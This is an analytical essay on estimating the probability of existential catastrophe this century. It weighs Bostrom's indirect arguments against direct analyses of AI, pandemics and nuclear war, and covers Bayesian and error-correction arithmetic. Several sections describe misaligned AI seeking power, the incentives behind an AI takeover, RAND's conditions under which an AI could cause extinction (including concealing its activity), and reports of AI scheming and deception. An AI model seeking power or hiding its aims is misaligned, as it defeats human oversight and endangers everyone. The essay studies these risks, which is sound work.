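# The probability of an existential catastrophe this century: weighing indirect arguments against direct analysis of technological hazards

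## The question and the two ways of answering it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) treats such disasters as a separate category, partly because people learn to manage ordinary dangers by trial and error but would have no second chance after an existential catastrophe. An all-out nuclear war, an engineered plague, a badly designed artificial intelligence or a large asteroid might cause one.

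How probable is it that one of these, or something nobody has thought of, will strike before about 2100? Well-known answers run from about 1 per cent to 25 per cent and more, partly because people disagree about the dangers and partly because they were answering different questions.

### Three kinds of disaster

Extinction means the death of all humans, which is a demanding standard. People live in many environments, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction, and one that left a few people alive with no prospect of descendants would not count until the last of them died. The paper also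 distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation, which need not lead to extinction or precede it.

Existential catastrophe includes both human extinction and outcomes in which people survive but their prospects are permanently ruined, such as a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Bostrom classes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as "endurable", though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

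A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity and from which recovery may be possible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the term has no single precise definition, so anyone who wants a forecast has to pick a threshold. For a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive.

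The estimates depend heavily on which term is used. Some of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates for 2100 as 9 per cent for a catastrophe and 1 per cent for extinction. Neither figure is their estimate of existential catastrophe. That estimate should be at least about 1 per cent, because extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, but it could be higher than 9 per cent, because a permanent tyranny would count even if it killed less than a tenth of humanity.

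The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six is for existential catastrophe by 2120. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, warns that it is not directly comparable with the tournament's forecasts.

### Probability as a degree of belief

There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, so the probabilities in this field are subjective. Each is a person's degree of belief, given the available evidence, that something will happen.

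On Bostrom's account, a risk exists whenever the people who have to decide cannot rule out the bad outcome, even if the objective chance later turns out to have been zero. His example is the first atomic bomb. Before the test in 1945, some of the people building the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere in a runaway reaction. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, the first that humans made, because nobody could be sure at the time. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) makes the same point with a cave. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe for you in this sense, even if it is empty.

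Failing to rule an outcome out shows only that its probability is above zero, which is not in itself a reason for alarm, since it is hard to rule anything out completely. How far above zero depends on the evidence. The 2013 paper defines the relevant probability more exactly than the earlier one does, as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence currently available. This probability can change even when the world stays the same. For example, the probability that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere fell as physicists did their calculations.

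A reassuring calculation does not settle the matter, because it may be wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such analysis in a thousand is seriously flawed, and that the true chance of disaster in those cases is one in a hundred. The possibility of error then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the figure in the analysis. Bostrom argues that the chance of error often matters more than the stated probability when that probability is tiny and the subject is poorly understood.

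Well-informed people can also assign very different probabilities to the same event. According to reports that Bostrom collects, President Kennedy at one point put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even", while the mathematician John von Neumann, an architect of early American nuclear strategy, was certain such a war would happen. The fact that it hasn't happened counts against von Neumann's certainty but barely counts against Kennedy's estimate, since an event with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen.

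In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number and giving it a technical-looking name. "P(doom)" stands for the probability of doom, and his example is a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent. The complaint is fair when a number is given without reasons, but less fair as an objection to using numbers at all. People have to decide what to do about these hazards either way, and a stated probability at least lets others check whether it fits the evidence.

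### Adding up the hazards, or reasoning from general facts

Section 8 of Bostrom's 2002 paper sets out two ways of estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe. He frames the question positively, as our chance of creating a "posthuman" world, a society of people whose technology has greatly enhanced their minds, bodies and lifespans. Existential disasters are the ways we could fail to create that world, or create it badly.

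The direct way is to analyse each way of failing, give it a probability, and subtract the total from one:

chance of success = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Bostrom sorts the failures into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people live on but never reach the posthuman stage. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that slowly and irreversibly loses what people value. Estimating how likely these failures are would require answers to hard engineering and political questions. One question he raises about nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules, is how much harder it is to design a worldwide defence against self-replicating microscopic robots than to design the robots.

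The subtraction works only if the probabilities can be added, which requires that no two of the events can both happen. The paper does not mention this condition. It holds if each pᵢ is the chance that hazard i is the one that causes the catastrophe. If each pᵢ is instead the chance that hazard i would strike were the others absent, and the hazards are independent, the chances of escaping each one have to be multiplied. Ten hazards of 5 per cent each sum to 50 per cent, but the chance of escaping all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the risk is about 40 per cent. The difference is negligible when there are only a few small hazards.

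A worse difficulty is that each of the four lists includes an entry for something unforeseen, and nobody can analyse the mechanism of a hazard that nobody has imagined. Bostrom ranks the hazards by rough likelihood but does not assign them probabilities or compute a total.

The indirect way starts from general features of the world. Bostrom finds only a few of them useful, and he values those because using them doesn't require guessing the details of future technology.

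One indirect argument starts from the fact that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Somewhere between a lifeless Earth-like planet and a civilisation visible across space, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past, a "Great Filter". We may have been lucky enough to pass it already, for instance at the origin of life, or it may lie ahead, perhaps because nearly every technological civilisation destroys itself. Bostrom thinks our evolutionary past contains enough plausible candidates for the filter that the argument yields only "subtle hints" at present, though discovering independently evolved life on another planet would make it more likely that the filter lies ahead.

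Observation selection effects are another constraint. They are limits on what can be observed that come from the conditions an observer needs in order to exist. However often life dies out on planets like ours, observers will always find themselves on a planet where it survived. Bostrom concludes that our long survival is poor evidence that life here is resilient. This weakens one reason to think the danger is low, but it doesn't show that the danger is high. He also discusses the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in the sequence of all humans is evidence that the sequence will probably be short, but he rejects its application to our actual case.

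According to Bostrom's simulation argument, if advanced civilisations commonly arise and run great numbers of detailed computer simulations of their ancestors, then most people with experiences like ours are inside a simulation. Someone who doesn't believe that we are in one must therefore believe either that we are almost certain never to reach the posthuman stage or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run such simulations in large numbers. Bostrom calls this conclusion pessimistic because it narrows the range of good futures one can consistently expect. The second option is compatible with a long future, so the argument doesn't single out extinction.

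The last constraint is psychological. People form their sense of what is realistic partly from films and novels, and the abrupt extinction of humanity, with no heroes and no warning, makes a dull story. Bostrom suspects that people therefore underestimate the risk of such catastrophes, and that correcting for this bias might raise the estimate of total risk. He admits that the wider research on how people misjudge risk is ambiguous, and that findings about personal risks may not apply to existential ones.

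As he presents them, none of these four arguments gives a probability. He then says, as a subjective opinion, that setting the probability of existential disaster lower than 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He adds that even a probability of about 1 per cent would merit very serious attention, because so much is at stake.

### What the 25 per cent covers

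The figure covers more than extinction, which makes it easy to misquote. Bostrom also counts "technological arrest", in which people survive but never make the transition to a posthuman world, as an existential disaster.

It also doesn't specify a time period. The next paragraph mentions "a couple of centuries or less", but only to say which risks are greatest over that period. The phrase "this century" came into the question later. Bostrom was using it by 2013, when he called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent total existential risk in this century "fairly typical" among people who had examined the subject, and acknowledged that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

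His footnote gives two weak supports for that range. One is an informal poll, mainly of academic experts on global catastrophic risks, whose median answer was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The other is the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year when setting its discount rate. Over a hundred years that compounds to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, but the assumption was not based on much investigation into how humanity might end. Both figures are also for extinction alone, while his range covers existential risk as a whole.

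At the Stern rate, a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the accumulated risk is about 10 per cent after a century and passes 25 per cent after about 288 years. Someone who says "25 per cent" with no deadline may therefore hold the same view as someone who says "10 per cent this century".

### Bayes's rule in odds form

Indirect arguments supply reasons to move an estimate up or down, so using them requires some way of saying how far. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, does this, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false: a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, and 25 per cent is 1 to 3. The rule is

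new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose a woman's neighbour travels for work one day in ten. Before she looks out of the window, the odds that he is away are 1 to 9. At noon she sees his morning paper still on the step. When he is away, the paper is there at noon on 90 per cent of days, and on the rest a friend has collected it. When he is at home, it is there at noon on 15 per cent of days. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/15, or 6. Multiplying the original odds by 6 gives new odds of 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6/(6 + 9), or 40 per cent. Seeing the paper makes his absence four times as probable, but he is still more likely to be at home.

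The ratio depends on both how likely the paper is to be on the step if he is away and how likely it is to be there if he is at home. She would expect to see it if he were away. But if he had never picked it up before evening, she would have expected it equally on the days he was at home. The ratio would then have been close to 1, and seeing the paper would have been almost no evidence that he was away.

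That evening his windows are dark. They are always dark when he is away and dark one evening in four when he is at home, which gives a ratio of 4. Multiplying again brings the odds to 24 to 9, or about 73 per cent. This second multiplication is valid only if the dark windows are evidence independent of the paper. If he might be at home in bed with flu, that would explain both the paper and the windows, so the second ratio should be smaller than 4.

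The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. The ratio of 6 that raised 10 per cent to 40 per cent raises 1 per cent to only about 6 per cent. For a reader who starts at 1 per cent to reach Bostrom's 25 per cent, the odds must rise from 1:99 to 1:3, so the combined evidence must be 33 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. An argument that doubles the odds would leave that reader at about 2 per cent.

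## Direct analysis of particular technologies

Analysing a hazard directly is one way to get the starting probability that Bayes's rule needs. The analyst picks a technology, works out what would have to happen for it to cause a catastrophe, and assigns a probability to each step. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) does this unusually explicitly, so it is a good example of how such an estimate works and where it can go wrong.

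### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was worried about one scenario in which people build AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and some of them have objectives that nobody intended. Those systems would try to gain control over money, computers and people, because such control is useful for nearly any objective, and humanity would permanently lose power over its future. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

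The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would achieve.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability in 2021 |
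|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
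| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Every figure after the first assumes that the premises above it are true. The 65 per cent for power-seeking, for instance, applies to a world where APS systems are feasible, people have strong reasons to build them and safe ones are much harder to make. That is what allows the multiplication:

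0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent.

His reasons are more useful than the figures themselves. On incentives, he allowed a one-in-five chance that AI systems that plan would not be very useful, perhaps because collections of narrow, specialised systems could do the same work. On alignment, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many bad systems before release unless they hid their objectives. On disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far too little to end human control, and that frightening accidents tend to provoke recalls, new laws and sometimes bans.

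Carlsmith advised readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he tried low-end and high-end figures for the premises, their product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures there for the separate premises.

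### Redoing the multiplication in 2026

The 65 per cent for feasibility was a forecast about decades of AI research, and it is now out of date. By late 2026 companies sell AI systems that plan and carry out long technical projects, and in some kinds of research the best systems outperform leading specialists. It is debatable whether any present system fully has all three of Carlsmith's properties, but much harder to argue that nobody will be able to build one by 2070. Raising feasibility to 100 per cent and leaving the other probabilities unchanged increases the product from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent.

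The incentives premise looks nearly as secure. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that developers are already trying to build more autonomous AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the customers for the most powerful systems are likely to be states that want more international influence. Setting this premise to 100 per cent as well gives an overall probability of 9.9 per cent.

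Recent evidence on the premises about alignment and power-seeking is mixed. In 2021 Carlsmith was unsure how often a system would pretend to be better aligned than it was. Vermeer reports that developers have since observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception, so deception is no longer just a hypothetical way for a dangerous system to look attractive. Carlsmith also noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, but if the systems are arriving now, there will be far less time. On the other hand, language models follow the sense of an instruction much better than the simple programs that alarmed earlier writers, and developers were able to detect the deception in these cases.

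The product depends heavily on the figure for alignment difficulty. If feasibility and incentives are treated as certain, increasing that figure from 40 to 60 per cent raises the product to about 15 per cent, and lowering it to 20 per cent returns the product to 5 per cent.

### Would such a system actually seek power?

The premises about alignment and power-seeking both depend on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some things, including power, help an agent to reach almost any goal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this thesis implies much less than people think. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for existential catastrophe has to show that AI systems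 would pursue power with so little regard for anything else that they would disempower humanity to get it.

The usual reason for expecting this is that training goes wrong, and Thorstad partly agrees. One agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in an environment with plenty of keys. But misalignment can be harmless, as it would be in an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Thorstad knows of no example nearly as severe as the argument requires, and many of the examples involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

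That exchange is decent evidence against the crudest fear, that a machine will take its orders too literally, but poor evidence about whether a system is hiding dangerous objectives. A system that was hiding them would give the same answer, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Thorstad himself notes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have little to gain from announcing its plan.

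Carlsmith's later thinking overlaps with this criticism. His essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* examines when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world. The answer depends on how much the system would gain compared with its best peaceful option, how strongly it objects to what takeover would require, how likely it is to succeed and how much it dislikes failing. If it could take over very easily, by many routes, a slight preference for the outcome might be enough, because some route would probably avoid whatever it objected to. If takeover is hard, the incentives are far less clear. Carlsmith suspects that many sceptics' underlying doubt is whether AI will ever be capable enough to take over so easily. He also thinks it is an open empirical question how well developers can shape a system's motives.

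Finding a gap in an argument does not make its conclusion improbable. Hadshar reviewed the evidence on misaligned power-seeking in 2023, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes her conclusion that "it is hard to be extremely confident" either that the existential risk is large or that there is none. If Thorstad persuades a reader to cut the power-seeking premise from 65 to 10 per cent, and the reader treats feasibility and incentives as certain, the estimated probability of existential catastrophe is still 1.5 per cent.

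### Could an AI kill everyone?

Carlsmith's argument ends in disempowerment, which people might survive. A 2025 RAND study examined the narrower question of whether an AI that set out to exterminate humanity could do it. According to Vermeer, the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by analysing scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

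Nuclear weapons failed the test. Pathogens were a plausible threat, though with a serious obstacle. Ordinary global warming failed because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce every year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The weak point in that plan is that the AI would have to run a chemical industry of that size without international monitors noticing and stopping it.

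The team also concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating once there were no people to support it. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and he gives no probability.

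The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a future AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. It added that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could take as long as it liked over any further steps.

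The point about control is good if the subject is existential catastrophe rather than extinction, but it is less convincing as an account of how an AI would take control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and an AI would first have to acquire that kind of force. The point about unexamined methods is hard to rebut, but it is of limited use because it applies to any analysis that finds a hazard to be small.

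### Engineered pandemics

For an engineered disease to end humanity, someone has to make one or more pathogens far worse than any in nature. The pathogens have to be released, by accident or on purpose, reach nearly everyone, and kill nearly everyone they reach, leaving survivors too few or too scattered to recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "stealth" scenario for the collapse of civilisation, in which an agent with a long incubation period and no early symptoms spreads to most of humanity.

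The chain of events leading to extinction is weakest near the end. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably push lethality close to 100 per cent, but some communities would isolate themselves, and extinction would require something that reached them too. Cheap equipment could also break the chain earlier. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* argues that protective gear such as masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could remove the vast majority of existential biological risk if people used them everywhere.

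People who know these facts still give very different estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins review, consider the likelihood of extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low" but do not rule it out. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century. Part of the gap exists because Ord's figure also includes permanent collapse, but that could explain the whole gap only if permanent collapse were far more likely than extinction.

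Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, searched Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for the argument behind the 1 in 30 estimate and found very little. Ord describes escapes from laboratories, the Soviet biological weapons programme with its 9,000 scientists, and the spread of cheap biotechnology to amateurs. Thorstad objects that none of this shows that anyone could make a pathogen capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In 2014 the US government commissioned a study of research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the worst outcome modelled in the thousand-page report was 80 million deaths. An expert Thorstad quotes thought the Soviet programme had never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.

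Some of these points are stronger than others. A pathogen could be a poor battlefield weapon, because it doesn't spare one's own side, and still be extremely dangerous to everybody. Thorstad also attacks Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, saying that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that one should imagine repeating natural pandemics in general, some of which might kill half or nine-tenths of the people they infected. The comments also point out that amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023.

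These replies don't answer Thorstad's main complaint. Carlsmith's critics can say which premise they reject and recompute the answer, but Ord gives no such chain of premises for his 1 in 30. This is a reason to give Ord's number little weight, but not to adopt a tiny one instead. Thorstad also finds Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower estimates poorly supported.

### Nuclear war

For nuclear weapons to cause an existential catastrophe, a war would have to break out, burning cities and industrial sites would have to send up enough smoke to dim the sunlight for years, harvests would have to fail around the world, and the famine would have to leave no survivors who could rebuild. Near misses give us evidence about the first step, but we have little historical evidence about the others.

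Climate modellers disagree about how much soot the fires of a nuclear war would produce and how widely it would spread. In the studies that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins compare, Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot, less spread and milder effects. The dispute matters a great deal for estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe, but much less for estimates of the chance of extinction, because even a death toll of 5 billion would leave about 3 billion people alive.

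The last step in the argument that nuclear war could cause extinction, from mass famine to no survivors, is the weakest. RAND's team assumed that an AI could fire all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads and still did not expect extinction. According to Vermeer, even explosions over the most flammable places would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

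Ord gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that time were 10 per cent (an invented figure), his estimate would mean that such a war had a 1 in 100 chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

### Adding the hazards together

*The Precipice* contains the best-known attempt at a complete list. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* goes through its main entries, which are for existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

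| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made hazards | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made hazards | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures sum to 19 per cent. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes an existential catastrophe is 18 per cent. Ord's total is one in six, or about 17 per cent. These differences are trivial compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, each of which Ord says could easily be three times too high or too low.

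AI accounts for most of the total estimated risk. *Critical review of The Precipice* attributes roughly ten of the seventeen percentage points to it and another three to engineered pandemics. Assuming the risks are independent, lowering the AI estimate to 1 in 30 would reduce the total to about 12 per cent, and raising it to 3 in 10 would increase the total to about 36 per cent. Tripling the estimate for nuclear war would add less than 0.2 percentage points.

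Independence is a doubtful assumption, because hazards can share causes. For any two events, the chance that at least one happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For two disasters with a 10 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one is 20 per cent if they can never happen together, 19 per cent if they are independent, and 10 per cent if they only ever happen together. Hostility between great powers, for example, might make both careless AI deployment and biological weapons more likely. Disasters would then tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than if we assumed independence.

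When safeguards can fail from a shared cause, by contrast, disaster becomes more likely. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. Both fail 1 per cent of the time if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they have a single common cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises this worry about essential institutions that all depend on the same AI models.

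Assessing each hazard separately also misses how hazards combine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. The fossil record contains a precedent, in which the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit an environment already stressed by huge volcanic eruptions.

A hypothetical example shows how much interactions between hazards can matter. Suppose that a nuclear war and a terrible engineered pandemic each have a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, and that either one alone would have a 1 per cent chance of ruining humanity. Assessing the two risks separately and adding them gives 0.2 per cent. If the events are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that both will happen. If the two together would have a 20 per cent chance of ruining humanity, the total risk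 is 0.38 per cent, nearly double the simple sum.

A list of hazards can also be incomplete. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The biologists argued that it would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, so it could spread widely and cause lethal infections. Neither Bostrom's 2002 list nor Ord's table names mirror bacteria, so adding up only the named hazards would have left them out. Ord includes an entry for unforeseen risks to cover such omissions.

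Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks has to rest on general facts. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that some of the most destructive technologies are recent and that science is still advancing, and they find it plausible that technologies nobody has yet developed pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. This argument is indirect, and unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of Ord's total, so even his list of particular hazards rests partly on indirect argument.

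### Long chains and missing routes

Splitting a scenario into many steps can make it look too unlikely. People are reluctant to assign a probability as high as 98 per cent to any statement about the future. If eight steps each deserve 98 per cent, their product is 85 per cent, but a cautious analyst who gives each step 90 per cent gets 43 per cent. People also struggle to imagine vividly that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone estimating whether AI would disempower humanity, given that it has already done a trillion dollars of damage, may still be picturing the world as it is today.

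Carlsmith discusses both problems. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He concedes that the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. With fewer premises, there is also a risk that a single innocent-looking step may hide several things that all have to happen.

A chain gives the probability of catastrophe by only one route, so leaving out other routes makes the estimate too low. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity, or a system that doesn't have all three of his properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He deliberately excludes people using AI to seize power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses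 that route, along with failures inside organisations, reckless competition, and a gradual transfer of decisions to AI that eventually becomes irreversible. The paper requires separate evidence for every link in these chains and gives no overall probability.

Vague labels make omissions hard to spot. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that "unaligned AI" might cover only systems that strategise to seize power, or might also include well-meaning systems that make terrible mistakes and obedient systems with malicious owners. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers only the first kind, his table may leave out a good deal of AI risk.

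Carlsmith also had two general doubts about his own argument. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong. Also, the people he talked to most about the subject were mostly already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, so anyone who lowers his 5 per cent because AI safety researchers are a self-selected group may be making the same correction twice.

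### When the analysis itself is wrong

The chance that a reassuring calculation is wrong can outweigh the risk it reports, as Bostrom argued. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

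The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar,

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose it says one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and thinks that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe would be only one in a thousand. Then

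P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one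 piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

If the argument for an estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true probability could be much higher but hardly any lower. With a moderate estimate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true probability is lower. Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

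Particle colliders illustrate how the chance of an error in a risk analysis can exceed the risk it reports. Some people feared that collisions at nearly the speed of light might create a black hole, turn the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter, or trigger a change in the vacuum of space that would destroy everything. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays constantly cause more violent collisions, and the Moon has survived them. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, one analysis put the risk from strange matter below 1 in 500 million a year. The analysis needed about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far more than the reported risk.

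Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the cosmic ray argument was flawed because it used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. The collider had been running for five years by then. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths (a figure chosen for illustration) and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be no more than about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low.

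Independent arguments can help because the reassurance is lost only if all of them fail. The collider's safety analysis had three arguments that black holes would not be a danger. Several physical theories imply that the holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, known physics suggests that they would be unable to shed their electric charge. A black hole would have to shed its charge to be dangerous when the ones made by cosmic rays were not. If both of these arguments failed, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and do not share a mistake, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

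The same correction does almost nothing to an estimate of 10 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged,

P(X) = (0.1 × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.0999

or 9.99 per cent. The possibility of error still contributes one in a million, but that is invisible beside 10 per cent.

For an argument like Carlsmith's, though, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is far too low. Suppose a reader thinks that an argument for 10 per cent has an even chance of being sound. The formula becomes 0.05 + 0.5 × P(X|not A), and the result depends heavily on the probability she would give to an AI catastrophe if she set the argument aside. If that probability is 2 per cent, her estimate is 6 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, her estimate is 15 per cent. She cannot get that probability from the argument itself, so she has to use other evidence, such as the record of past disasters.

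## Track records and base rates

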